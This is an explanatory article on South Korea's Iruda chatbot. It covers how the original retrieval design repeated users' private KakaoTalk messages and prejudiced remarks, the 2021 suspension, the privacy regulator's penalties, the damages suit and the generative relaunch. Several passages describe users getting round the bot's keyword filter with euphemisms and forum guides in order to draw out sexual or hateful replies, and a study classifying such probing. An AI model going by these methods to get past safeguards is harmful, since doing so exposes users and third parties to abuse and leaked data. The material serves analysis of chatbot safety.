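# Scatter Lab, its chief executive Kim Jong-yoon and the Iruda chatbot

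## Scatter Lab and the launch and withdrawal of Iruda, 2020–2021

Scatter Lab is a South Korean startup that makes AI chat products. Kim Jong-yoon, its chief executive, co-founded it in Seoul in 2011. Its best-known product is Iruda (also romanised as Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company launched Iruda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 11 January 2021. By then, screenshots of Iruda's hateful replies had spread online, and users of an older Scatter Lab app had learned that the company had used their private conversations to build the chatbot. The company released a rebuilt Iruda in October 2022 and Zeta, an app in which users play out stories with AI characters, in 2024.

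### The company before Iruda

Scatter Lab analysed other people's chat messages from early on. Students from Singapore Management University (2015), who wrote to Kim before a study trip to South Korea, reported that the company had by then launched two apps meant to improve romantic relationships by interpreting text messages. One of its early apps, Text At, analysed conversations that users submitted from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, which is run by a separate company, Kakao. Another, Ginger, read the messages that partners exchanged in Between, an app for couples, and alerted a user when negative expressions were increasing or when it was past the partner's bedtime. The startup news site beSUCCESS reported that Kim said the idea came to him from *Her*, the film about a man and an AI in love. It also reported an early investment of 1.3 billion won in the company, half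 from SoftBank Ventures and half from KTB.

Science of Love, which came out in 2016, sold a similar service to KakaoTalk users. A user exported a conversation, paid about $4.50 and received a report on whether the other person had romantic feelings, based on average reply times, who tended to text first, and the phrases and emoticons used. Oh points out in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that only one of the two people in each conversation had agreed to share it. Oh puts the company's funding before Iruda at more than 6.4 billion won (about $5 million), with the games company NCSOFT among the investors. Scatter Lab later put its total funding at $34 million.

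### How Iruda 1.0 chose its replies

The first version of Iruda chose its replies from messages that real people had already sent, rather than writing new ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the data protection regulator's findings, describes two uses of the KakaoTalk messages that Scatter Lab had gathered through Text At and Science of Love. The company used billions of them to train a model on how people tend to reply to different messages. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into the database from which Iruda took its replies.

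When a user sent a message, the model ranked stored messages by how well each would follow the conversation so far, and the system sent the top candidate as the reply. Systems of this type usually turn the conversation and every stored message into lists of numbers (vectors) and look for stored vectors close to the conversation's. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab also spoke of storing data as vector values. Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* quotes the company's blog, which described an algorithm that "finds the best responses depending on the context". Iruda sounded so much like a young woman texting because its replies were messages young women had typed on their phones.

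An invented exchange shows how a reply could also reveal private information. A user writes that she is hungry and asks where to eat. The database contains "me too, I skipped lunch", "the bus is late again" and "go to Minji's mum's place behind the station, say I sent you". Suppose the model scores them 0.71, 0.08 and 0.83 for fit. The chatbot sends the third message, which works well as conversation because it is friendly and answers the question. But it also tells a stranger the name of somebody's friend and where her mother works. The score measures only fit, so it doesn't penalise this disclosure, and a specific message will often fit better than a vague one.

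Scatter Lab argued in January 2021 that the database could not leak personal information because it held only separate, independent sentences, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021). This is weak reassurance because a single sentence can contain a name.

Prejudiced remarks get through in the same way. Suppose the user now asks what Iruda thinks of people who put pineapple on pizza, and the best-fitting stored message is "ugh, can't stand them, they give me the creeps". Whoever typed it may have been talking about pigeons, but as a reply to a question about a group of people, it becomes a remark about that group.

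A keyword filter blocks any message that contains a word on a banned list, and no sensible list would catch the pigeon sentence. Adding "creeps" would block plenty of innocent talk about horror films and still let "they make my skin crawl" through. The hostility comes from the combination of question and answer, which a filter that checks words one at a time can't detect. Banning the topic in the user's question works better, but it also blocks kind answers, and users soon find another word for the topic.

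Nobody outside the company can tell how many of Iruda's hateful replies were accidents of this kind and how many reflected prejudices that someone had expressed to a partner. Oh notes that Scatter Lab never disclosed whether Science of Love conversations contained abusive or discriminatory talk.

### Three weeks on Facebook Messenger

Iruda gained users quickly. By early January it had more than 320,000, 85% of them teenagers, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*. Yonhap reported in *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) that it had more than 750,000 by the time it was suspended.

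The first trouble came from users who sexualised Iruda. On 30 December, a user of Arca.live, a male-dominated forum, posted about doing so, and guides to drawing the bot into sexual conversations circulated on such forums. Scatter Lab had put sexual words on its banned list, but users got round it with euphemisms, Choi found in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*.

Users probably did not teach Iruda, though some of the press said they had. Daum News' *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (2021) described users' messages as feeding straight into the bot's learning. Kim said that Iruda would not immediately learn from its conversations with users, and Oh likewise concludes that it drew on a database that existed before the launch. Since the model matched candidate replies against the conversation so far, someone who wrote suggestively for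 ten turns would presumably get suggestive replies, but only in their own chat. Users could therefore coax sexual replies out of Iruda, but they had not supplied the hateful ones.

Iruda's hateful replies became a public issue around 9 January. When asked about lesbians, Iruda answered with "disgusting" and "creepy". According to Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*, it also said that Black people looked creepy, a disabled person had no choice but to die, and subway seats for pregnant women were disgusting. The South China Morning Post reported that it made hateful remarks about the #MeToo movement as well.

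All of this evidence consists of screenshots that users chose to post, which do not show how often Iruda answered this way. Some of the questions were also leading. In one exchange that circulated, the user asked why Iruda disliked lesbians, and a system designed to give a fitting continuation will tend to give one that matches the premise. But the company did not dispute that the replies were real and said it had already dealt with the known cases.

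A third complaint followed within a day or so, when Science of Love users recognised that their chats had gone into Iruda. Real names and bank account numbers reportedly surfaced, and a hashtag campaign to stop the service began.

### What Kim and the company said

Kim first responded on 8 January, in a question-and-answer post on the development team's blog, when the controversy was still mainly about sexual messages. He wrote that he had expected the problem, because earlier services had shown the company that people would behave towards an AI in socially unacceptable ways. He thought neither the user's gender nor the bot's made much difference. Scatter Lab had blocked certain keywords in advance and kept adding ones it had missed, but keywords could not stop every inappropriate conversation.

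The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reported that the company also planned to use hostile messages as training material and expected the first results by the end of March. Labelers would mark which language was acceptable before the model learned from users' messages. Kim pointed to this step when people compared Iruda with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that turned racist on Twitter in 2016 and lasted 16 hours. He thought Tay had learned directly from its users.

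Kim was right about keyword filters. But Scatter Lab expected abuse and knew its filter would not stop it, so it had good reason to do the labelling before opening Iruda to the public. The plan also addressed only what users might teach Iruda, while the replies that caused the uproar the next day had a different source, by the company's own account of the system.

Kim said that the company had considered male and female bots and that the female one happened to be ready first. The chief product officer, Choi Yaeji, explained the choice more fully in a broadcast interview that Oh translates. She said that most of the development team were women and expected to write a female character better, and that the main intended audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties.

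By 10 January Scatter Lab had apologised to Science of Love users for not telling them specifically that it would use their data in new services, and had offered to delete the data of anyone who objected. Hwang reported in *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"* that journalists gathered at the company's office in Seoul's Seongdong district the next day, and that an official told them the statement was late because outside lawyers were reviewing it.

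In its statement of 11 January, Scatter Lab suspended Iruda and apologised for the chatbot's discriminatory remarks about minorities. It said that it had filtered hateful expressions whenever it found them in beta testing, that it was now adding newly discovered ones to the filter, and that Iruda would return after a period of improvement. It maintained that its use of Science of Love messages fell within the privacy policy, and regretted only that it had not communicated this clearly enough. According to Bu, in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, the company also said that it had removed names, phone numbers and addresses, which conflicted with what the regulator found that April.

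In the announcement, Kim compared Iruda to an immature child who had just begun talking to people. Oh objects that the comparison shifts responsibility from the developers to everyone who talked to the bot. The comparison is also inaccurate, because a child who gives offence may notice and do better next time, whereas Iruda 1.0 would keep sending the same stored message in the same context until an employee changed the database, the filter or the model.

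Scatter Lab apologised for its handling of personal data at about 11 p.m. on 13 January, hours after investigators from the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the data protection regulator, and the Korea Internet & Security Agency had visited its office. It promised a fact-finding committee, a permanent data protection system involving outside experts, and stronger security training. It admitted that it had left insufficiently anonymised chat samples on the code-sharing site GitHub. It said it would delete the data of users who asked, but did not explain how to ask. It still saw no legal problem with the consent it had obtained.

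Scatter Lab had already issued a formal apology on the 11th, two days before the one that Cho, in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, calls the company's first official apology. On the 13th, the company apologized for the first time for how it had managed the data; in its statement of the 11th, it had regretted only poor communication. Chae (2021), in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, reported on the 14th an emailed version that also dealt with the offensive remarks, so coverage of the two apologies overlaps.

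Deletion on request did not satisfy users who wanted everything destroyed. On 15 January, Scatter Lab said that once the official investigation ended, it would discard Iruda's entire database and the conversation model trained for it, and build a new system from scratch. It had not decided whether to keep the character. It would still delete the original Science of Love and Text At conversations only for users who asked, but it promised not to use such data in future conversation models.

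Later sources cover some of these promises. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reported in 2023 that the company had discarded all its previous training data for the new Iruda. According to Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, the bot returned with a generative model, which composes its own sentences, so that it would no longer repeat lines that people had written. The training results due by the end of March could not be used in a public service because Iruda was offline. Oh's history of the company's response, which covers the period from the suspension to the ethics guidelines of 2022, does not mention any report from the fact-finding committee.

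### The argument over responsibility

Lee Jae-woong, who founded the web portal Daum and had run the car-sharing company Socar, blamed the company rather than the users who abused the bot. He argued that Scatter Lab had released a service that fell below socially agreed standards, and that even if it had not foreseen the misuse, it should have filtered out discrimination from the start. He wanted the company to suspend Iruda, test it against minimum standards on discrimination and hate, and resume the service only if it passed. He also thought the persona was a mistake. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) quotes him as saying that women of that age are easy targets for sexual harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had considered this would have chosen a different age and gender.

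Namgung Hoon, then chief executive of Kakao Games, sided with Scatter Lab, according to Bu in *Kakao Games' Namgung Hoon on AI 'Iruda' Controversy*. He argued that Iruda had merely exposed the hatred its generation already held, and that society ought to reflect. He would not have accepted such answers from an AI teacher or counsellor, but he saw Iruda as one of many entertainment characters to come. He worried that ill-judged regulation would stifle a young industry, and he applauded the company for launching the chatbot.

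This defence assumes that Iruda only reflected what people said, which was not quite true. Oh, citing the company's later ethics guideline, reports that Scatter Lab had filtered out messages that did not suit a female student, such as talk of military service or professional work. The company was therefore already deciding what the bot could say. However, talk of military service is far easier to find in 100 million messages than contempt is, for the reason the pigeon sentence illustrates. Jeon Chang-bae, who chaired the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, said that the proper safeguard would have been a separate AI to screen the language data, but that technical limits ruled this out at the time. He still held the firm responsible for opening an ill-prepared service to the public without enough simulation and beta testing.

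On 11 January, Jeon's association called for Iruda to be taken down and brought back once it met ethical guidelines. Lim reported in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* that the association also told users that sexually harassing a chatbot might not be a legal problem but was certainly an ethical one. The association, Lee Jae-woong and Scatter Lab thus held similar views on whether Iruda should be relaunched. Angry Science of Love users were less forgiving, and on 12 January one of them petitioned the presidential office to have the service terminated and all the stored personal data discarded.

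The sharper disagreement was over law. The lawmaker Jang Hye-young had proposed an anti-discrimination bill, and Lee Jae-woong wanted it to apply to chatbots, AI job interviews and news services if it passed. Civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, called for specific legal rules after what they described as a violation of 10 billion pieces of personal information. Namgung feared that the government would regulate too soon. The official investigation covered only personal data, and Chae observed on 14 January that nobody had reported any inquiry into Iruda's remarks.

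## The KakaoTalk data: the regulator's ruling and the damages suit

The PIPC examined how Scatter Lab had obtained the KakaoTalk messages used to build Iruda and whether the people who submitted them had agreed to that use. In April 2021 it penalised the company for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), South Korea's data protection law. A group of users also sued, and in June 2025 a Seoul court awarded them damages.

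### How private messages reached Iruda

Scatter Lab got the messages from users of Text At and Science of Love, not from Kakao, and kept the conversations after analysing them. Science of Love alone had 2.3 million downloads in South Korea, according to Kim Bo-eun's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*. Scatter Lab advertised that the app had collected 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations to power its AI, though the figure must refer to individual messages.

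From February 2020 to January 2021, Scatter Lab used this material to build and run Iruda. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the regulator counted about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, an average of nearly 15,700 each. Scatter Lab trained its model on them without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses they contained. The 100 million messages in the response database were about 1% of the total.

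A phone number was less dangerous in the training data than in the response database because the model could not reproduce a number it had processed. But anyone who obtained the training data could have read intimate conversations with the names still attached.

As Oh pointed out, the other person in each conversation had not agreed to share it. If a woman uploaded a year of chats with her boyfriend, perhaps half of the messages would be his. He would not have logged in to the app or seen its privacy policy, and he might never learn of the upload. In January 2021 the company offered to delete data on request, but this was of little use to people who did not know it had their messages. Some of the women whose messages Iruda repeated may have been customers' partners rather than customers themselves.

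The PIPC seems not to have addressed this problem. Jo and the Future of Privacy Forum report no finding about the people users were talking to. Neither does *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service’s Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), a lawyer's note on the decision. All three describe what the apps' users had or had not agreed to. The figure of 600,000 also counts only users. If each user submitted one conversation with a different person who used neither app, about 1.2 million people had messages in the data.

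This gap is strange because the partner's complaint is simpler than the user's. Nobody had shown the partner any clause in a privacy policy, whereas the regulator had to work out what users could have understood from one to decide whether they had consented.

### The complaints and the investigation

Months before the regulator ruled, civic groups objected to the way Scatter Lab obtained consent. On 13 January 2021, Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Korean Progressive Network and the Information Rights Research Institute urged the PIPC to investigate thoroughly and punish the company strictly. According to Choi's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, the groups argued that Science of Love had no real request for consent, only a line stating that by logging in the user agreed to the privacy policy. They held that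 PIPA requires a company to obtain consent for each item separately.

In February the groups also petitioned the National Human Rights Commission, together with a coalition campaigning for an anti-discrimination law. According to Lee's *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they asked for an investigation and policy recommendations. The Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination, so it could in principle consider Iruda's remarks about minorities, which lay outside the PIPC's remit.

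The groups also blamed the government. Daum's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021) quotes them as saying that the government had only "emphasized fostering the 'big data industry'" and pushed for a revision of the law. They presumably meant the 2020 amendments, which let companies use pseudonymised data without consent for certain purposes. Pseudonymised data is personal data altered so that it no longer identifies anyone without additional information.

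Hyiu, a policy activist at the Korean Progressive Network, was milder in an interview with Kim Bo-eun that also covered a privacy lapse in Kakao's map service. She did not think the tech firms had intended to mishandle data, and blamed missing rules and companies' lack of awareness. The PIPC later found Scatter Lab at fault under existing law, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that rules were missing.

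The PIPC investigated for about 100 days from 12 January 2021. It consulted companies, lawyers, academics and civic groups on how AI developers handle personal data, and its members discussed the case at several meetings before deciding it on 28 April.

### The eight violations

Jo's report of the decision gives the violations by service. On Text At and Science of Love, Scatter Lab had:

1. collected personal data without informing users clearly and obtaining their consent;
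2. collected the data of children under 14 without the consent of a parent or guardian;
3. processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent;
4. failed to destroy the data of members who had left;
5. failed to destroy, or to store separately, the data of users who had been inactive for more than a year.

In developing and running Iruda, it had:

6. collected the data of children under 14 without the consent of a parent or guardian;
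7. used KakaoTalk messages to train and operate the chatbot, which went beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.

On GitHub, it had:

8. published pseudonymised data that included information usable for identifying particular people.

Five of the eight violations concern the older apps and would have been violations even if Scatter Lab had never built a chatbot. They also made the chatbot's data worse. If the company had deleted the conversations of people who closed their accounts, it could not have trained anything on them later. A service that invites people to upload messages between lovers will also receive messages about sex, so the rarity of such material can hardly explain why the company did not get the separate consent it needed.

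### Why "new service development" was not consent

Scatter Lab's legal position in January 2021 was that users had agreed to the use of their data for Iruda, which was a new service. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" as a permitted use of personal data, and the company treated logging in as acceptance of the policy.

The PIPC rejected this. It held that nobody could foresee Iruda from the words "new service development", and that logging in therefore did not amount to agreeing to it. A user who noticed the clause might have expected another feature for analysing relationships, but not a chatbot that would send her messages to strangers. The regulator added that such a vague clause restricts people's control over their own information and exposes them to harm they cannot predict. It concluded that Scatter Lab had used the data beyond the purpose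 for which it was collected.

This finding covered training the model as well as the response database. That made it more important for other AI companies, because many of them would like to train models on data they gathered for another purpose, even though few would quote customers' private messages to the public.

Park, a partner at the law firm Shin & Kim, describes a dilemma for companies. They often think of a new use for data only after collecting it, when it is difficult to ask everyone for consent again, so they word the original request broadly to cover any use they may think of later. But the broader the wording, the less users can tell what will happen to their data, and the weaker their consent becomes.

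Pseudonymisation is the obvious solution, and Park reads the 2020 amendments as permitting it for developing new services. He objects on practical grounds, because chat messages are unstructured data, with no fixed fields for name, number and address that a company could delete. A program can find a mobile number by its pattern, but it will do much worse with "the dentist two doors down from us, the one whose wife left", which contains no name or number and would still identify the man to his neighbours.

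Park suggests that the authorities should not punish a company that misses such details without intent or gross negligence, though he concedes that companies would still struggle to judge how much removal is enough. He also considers South Korea's regulatory sandbox, which temporarily exempts new products from certain rules. He thinks the sandbox could legally cover data protection rules but suits them poorly because they protect individuals' rights. He would rather have parliament define the fair use of data.

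His worry is fair for a company that tries to clean its data and falls short, but it doesn't help Scatter Lab much. The PIPC found that the company made no attempt to clean the data when training Iruda's model, not even for phone numbers, which are about the easiest personal details to find.

However, Yoon Jong-in, who chaired the PIPC, said that "even the experts did not agree" about the case, in the Future of Privacy Forum's translation. He said the debate had been more intense than ever before and the commission had decided only after very careful review. The forum does not report which points divided the experts.

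### The messages on GitHub

In October 2019, more than a year before Iruda's launch, Scatter Lab posted AI models on GitHub for other developers, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages included 22 first names without surnames, 34 place names, people's gender, and whether the two people talking were friends or lovers. The post stayed up until January 2021.

This violation differs from the one over consent. PIPA allows a company to process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest, but under Article 28-2(2) a company that gives such data to a third party "shall not include information that may be used to identify a certain individual". The PIPC treated the sample as pseudonymised data and found that it still contained such information. Scatter Lab had made the sample available to anyone by posting it on a public site.

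How serious this was depends partly on how precise the place names were. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that they did not include districts or neighbourhoods, but Jo and Park both write that they did. Park, writing in Korean, is probably closer to the regulator's wording. A neighbourhood narrows the search to some thousands of people, compared with millions for "Seoul". A colleague who read that a woman called Minji lived in a certain neighbourhood and was quarrelling with her boyfriend might recognise her at once, though a stranger would probably not find her.

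The sample was tiny compared with the 9.4 billion messages, and at most about one in sixty-five of its messages contained a name, if each name appeared once. However, people could download the sample as a file, and removing the page in January 2021 did not delete the copies they had already made.

### The children's data

Scatter Lab set no age limit for signing up to any of the three services. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) gives the regulator's figures for children under 14: 48,000 on Text At, 120,000 on Science of Love and 39,000 on Iruda. These total 207,000, though children who used more than one service may be counted more than once.

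The children on Iruda had chatted with the bot, but their messages were not necessarily in its response database. They made up about 5% of Iruda's 750,000 users. Most users were teenagers, so the company had good reason to expect younger children as well, but it did not check. After the ruling, it said it was working to restrict its services for under-14s.

### The penalty and the company's response

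The PIPC ordered Scatter Lab to correct its practices and pay 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), made up of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. It was the first time South Korea had sanctioned a company for the indiscriminate use of personal data in AI technology. Yoon said the case made clear that a company may not use information from one service in others without clearly informing people and obtaining their consent.

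The penalty comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. It was less than 2% of what investors had put into the company before Iruda. Korean law ties this kind of surcharge to revenue from the business concerned, which probably kept the penalty low for a young startup. None of the money went to users. The bad publicity and the loss of Iruda's database and model surely hurt Scatter Lab more than the penalty did.

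The company said it took full responsibility. In a press release that evening, it spoke of "a heavy sense of social responsibility as an AI tech company" and promised to carry out the corrective measures and comply with the law and industry guidelines. Its tone had clearly changed since January, when it saw no legal problem with the consent it had obtained from users. But in the passages Yonhap quoted, it did not say whether it now accepted the regulator's view of that consent, and it later contested the users' claims in court.

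### The damages suit

Users began to organise a suit within two weeks of Iruda's suspension. Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that 286 people had applied through a website for joint lawsuits by the evening of 21 January 2021. The law firm Taerim, which represented them, closed the first round of applications and left open whether it would recruit more people.

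The users who planned to sue for damages first asked a court to preserve both the 100 million messages in Iruda's database and the original 10 billion. Scatter Lab had just promised to destroy the database and Iruda's model once the official investigation ended. Other users had been demanding that their messages be deleted, but claimants might need the database to prove that their messages had been in it. They planned to file the suit after the government published its findings.

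The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025, more than four years after the PIPC's decision. It found that Scatter Lab had used the data without clear, meaningful consent, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was "scientific research" and so exempt from the consent requirement.

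Scatter Lab needed to win on both, because PIPA's research exemption applies only to pseudonymised data. Hogan Lovells reports the outcome but not the court's detailed reasoning. The argument about pseudonymisation had an obvious weakness, though, because the PIPC had already found names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. Park adds that the regulator believed Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised the chats in the response database either.

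The argument about research had some basis, because PIPA's definition of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. Scatter Lab could plausibly have called the training of a language model research if it had removed the personal details first. Sending a woman's old messages to 750,000 people on Facebook Messenger is much harder to describe as research. The timing was also a problem, because the exemption came into force in August 2020 and the company had been using the messages for Iruda since February.

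The court awarded between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won per person, presumably giving more to people whose messages had exposed more about them. The regulator's penalty came to 172 won per user, so the awards were roughly 580 to 2,300 times as large.

Only the plaintiffs receive these awards. English-language reports call the case a class action, which in the United States can cover people who never signed up, but here users had to join the suit. Hogan Lovells does not state how many plaintiffs there were at the time of the judgment. MLex's *South Korean AI chatbot developer faces class action lawsuit over data breach* refers to hundreds of affected users, which is consistent with the 286 who applied in the first round. If all 286 stayed to the end and nobody else joined, the company would owe between 28.6 million and 114.4 million won, at most slightly more than it had paid the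 regulator.

If all 600,000 users could claim 100,000 won each, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won, or about $44 million, which is more than the $34 million it later gave as its total funding. The great majority of users received nothing, and partners who had never opened either app would have had to discover that their messages were in the data before they could sue.

*South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reported on 15 July 2025 that Scatter Lab had appealed. Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective but under appeal, and no result appears to be public.

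## The relaunch as Iruda 2.0 in 2022

Scatter Lab officially launched Iruda 2.0 on 27 October 2022, about 21 months after suspending the first version. The chatbot still had the persona of a young female student, but it now used a generative model to produce its replies and ran on Nutty, the company's own messaging app, instead of Facebook Messenger.

### From suspension to relaunch

Kim was planning to relaunch Iruda when he spoke to Chae (2021) for *Lee Lu-da 2.0* in August 2021. The company said it had by then erased the first version's data. Kim did not yet know when the new version would be ready.

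Kim admitted that testing had been inadequate. Some 2,000 people had tried Iruda over about six months before the 2020 launch, and the company had built its list of banned words from their conversations. By Kim's count, 820,000 people then talked to the bot, somewhat more than Yonhap's figure of 750,000. If one user in 10,000 finds a particular trick for getting a hateful reply, a pilot of 2,000 people has only about an 18% chance of including anyone who finds it, while 820,000 users would include about 82.

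Scatter Lab opened the service in stages the second time. Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* reports that Iruda 2.0 was in pilot operation by 8 June 2022, and Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* reports that it was in open beta by 26 August. From 4 to 23 October, the company compared the release version with the previous model, so the versions people tried that summer probably ran on an older model than the one it launched.

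### Writing replies instead of choosing them

Iruda 1.0 could only send messages that somebody had already typed. Shin, in *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*, dates Scatter Lab's switch to a generative model, which it called Luda Gen1, to October 2022. Such a model takes in the conversation so far, gives each possible next word or fragment a probability, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

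Iruda 2.0 would probably not mention Minji's mum's place to the hungry user who asks where to eat. Its generative model was trained on many people's answers to such questions and might write "noodles? I know somewhere good". It is also less likely to repeat the accident with the pigeon remark, because it generates each answer based on the question.

But it can still write something hateful. A model trained on people's chats learns their contempt as well as their jokes, and users can still prompt hostile answers with leading questions. Language models also memorise some of their training data, especially passages that occur many times. If one landlord's phone number appeared in hundreds of conversations, the model might supply it when a user mentioned calling the landlord.

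Kim made the protection sound more complete than this. He told Chae that Iruda would say only "completely new sentences", because it learned the structure of a sentence and changed the content. In his example, "I'm still doing this" became "I'm working hard". Scatter Lab made much the same promise in its launch announcement, as Asia Economy reported it in 2022. But no chatbot can entirely avoid repeating sentences people have written, since thousands have typed "me too", and even a new sentence can contain a real person's name. Scatter Lab could have compared each reply with the training data and rejected long matches, but neither account mentions such a check.

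### The new training data

Removing personal information before training therefore mattered a great deal, because a model can't reproduce a phone number that was never in its training data. Scatter Lab said it had pseudonymised the personal information in the new training database. Kim had claimed in a 2021 interview that the company's process was stricter than the government suggested and that outside experts evaluated it regularly, though he did not name them. Park's practical objection to pseudonymising chat messages applies to careful companies too.

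Some of the new data may have come from Science of Love, even though Scatter Lab had promised in January 2021 not to use the app's conversations in future models. By August, Kim was saying that the company had updated the app's terms and was again asking users for consent to collect and use their conversations. Perhaps the promise covered only messages it already held. New consent would answer the regulator's main objection if the request mentioned a chatbot. But Kim spoke only of asking the app's users, so their partners apparently still had no say.

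He also defended the old database, saying Scatter Lab had removed "all the letters and numbers" from it so that Iruda could not leak passwords, bank accounts, phone numbers or addresses. He presumably meant Latin letters, since Iruda needed Korean ones to write its replies. That would remove most phone numbers but leave names and street names intact. He added that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". If "mosaics" means that someone had pixelated part of the image, this is poor evidence of fakery, because people pixelate real bank details to hide them.

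To reduce prejudice, the company trained the new Iruda on data without specific gender or age information, Asia Economy reported in 2023. Kim had also described having three people check the data for discrimination. He noted that "I don't like that person" may be harmless or discriminatory depending on the context. Three reviewers will catch one another's slips but may all miss a prejudice they share.

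The company planned to keep adding data. In a 2022 interview with Yozm IT, *황성구 스캐터랩 CTO “관계의 가치를 기술로 구현하고 싶은 분들을 환영합니다”*, its chief technology officer, Hwang Seong-gu, described a system for continual learning from real-world data. If that data included Iruda's own chats, users could now influence the model in a way they probably could not in 2020, and the labelling would have to filter out any abuse they typed.

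### The safeguards

The ethics checklist came out of a policy forum that the Ministry of Science and ICT set up in February 2022, with 30 experts as its first members. The ministry ran its meetings with two public institutes, the Korea Information Society Development Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association. Scatter Lab shared a draft there in June, and Kim presented the final draft on 26 August, alongside companies that made wildfire-detection and AI writing tools. The ministry wanted to turn these companies' experience into checklists that others in each field could use. Eom Yeol, the ministry's AI policy officer, told the August meeting that companies' own efforts were crucial and that the ministry would support self-regulation.

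Scatter Lab voluntarily undertook to follow its own checklist. Breaking it carried no fine, unlike breaking PIPA, but the checklist covered behaviour that the data protection regulator had no power to judge. The company said it had introduced an abuse-detection model and a system of penalties for users based on the checklist.

The detection model checks users' messages for sexual content, aggression and bias. When it detects any, Iruda either avoids the subject or sends a prepared reply. For instance, it answers a message attacking a minority with "Isn't that a prejudice?" This works well against leading questions because it prevents the generative model from completing the user's hostile thought. It is less useful when the generative model gives a hostile reply to an innocent question, because the user's message contains nothing to detect.

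Penalties make false alarms more harmful. Suppose 2% of messages are abusive, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless messages. Out of every 1,000 messages, it would flag 18 abusive ones and 49 harmless ones. A prepared reply to a harmless message is merely awkward, but a harmless user who loses access to the service has good reason to complain. A sensible system would therefore wait for repeated offences before punishing anyone. Asia Economy reports that the company planned to strengthen its penalties but does not describe them.

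Scatter Lab also promised to keep monitoring "issue keywords" after the launch. Keywords had failed as the main defence in 2020, but they are better suited to monitoring. A sudden rise in messages containing a new insult or the name of a person in the news can alert employees to a subject that is new to the detection model.

### What people tried with Iruda

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how hard it is to recognise abuse. It tested whether GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, could identify what each user was trying to do in 609 conversations. Users had posted these as screenshots on an Iruda forum on DC Inside, a South Korean site similar to Reddit. The study appeared more than two years after the relaunch, but the posts date from between the service's launch and its shutdown, so it covers Iruda 1.0.

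Three Korean speakers had already sorted the conversations by purpose for an earlier project:

| What the user was doing | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting, with no test in mind | 300 | 49% |
| Testing the technology | 109 | 18% |
| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 | 11% |
| Dating simulation or "taming" the bot | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Trying to extract private information | 20 | 3% |

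"Taming" here means treating Iruda as a sexual object and training it to respond as the user likes. Some attempts to extract private information concerned the character's invented life, such as where she studied.

About half of the conversations were ordinary chat, even on a forum where people showed off their results. These proportions can't be generalized to all Iruda users, because people have little reason to post everyday conversations. Fans may also have posted more affectionate exchanges than critics would have.

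GPT-4 was poor at identifying the purpose. Its label matched the human label 38% of the time, while always answering "no test" would have matched 49% of the time. It mislabelled ordinary chat as tests. It recognised taming and requests for private information fairly well, but it often mistook attempts to make Iruda share a hateful opinion for technical tests. The human labellers did not always agree with each other either, and GPT-4 had only a one-line description of each category. Newer models would probably do better.

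A detector built for Iruda has an easier task, since it can flag an aggressive message without working out why the user sent it. Even so, GPT-4 had trouble with the same problem that caused the uproar in January 2021, when users drew prejudiced opinions out of Iruda. Choi and colleagues also warn that safeguards designed for general assistants may be too sensitive for a social chatbot and spoil normal conversation. This was a concern for Scatter Lab too, because conversation was its product.

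### The company's own test

Scatter Lab published results from its October trial the day before the launch. It called the trial a split test, which normally means giving some users the new version and others the old one over the same period. Users of the new version had about 40% more conversation per week, took 85% more screenshots and sent 63% more photos, which the new model could recognise and discuss. The proportion who exchanged more than 300 messages on their first day was 67% higher.

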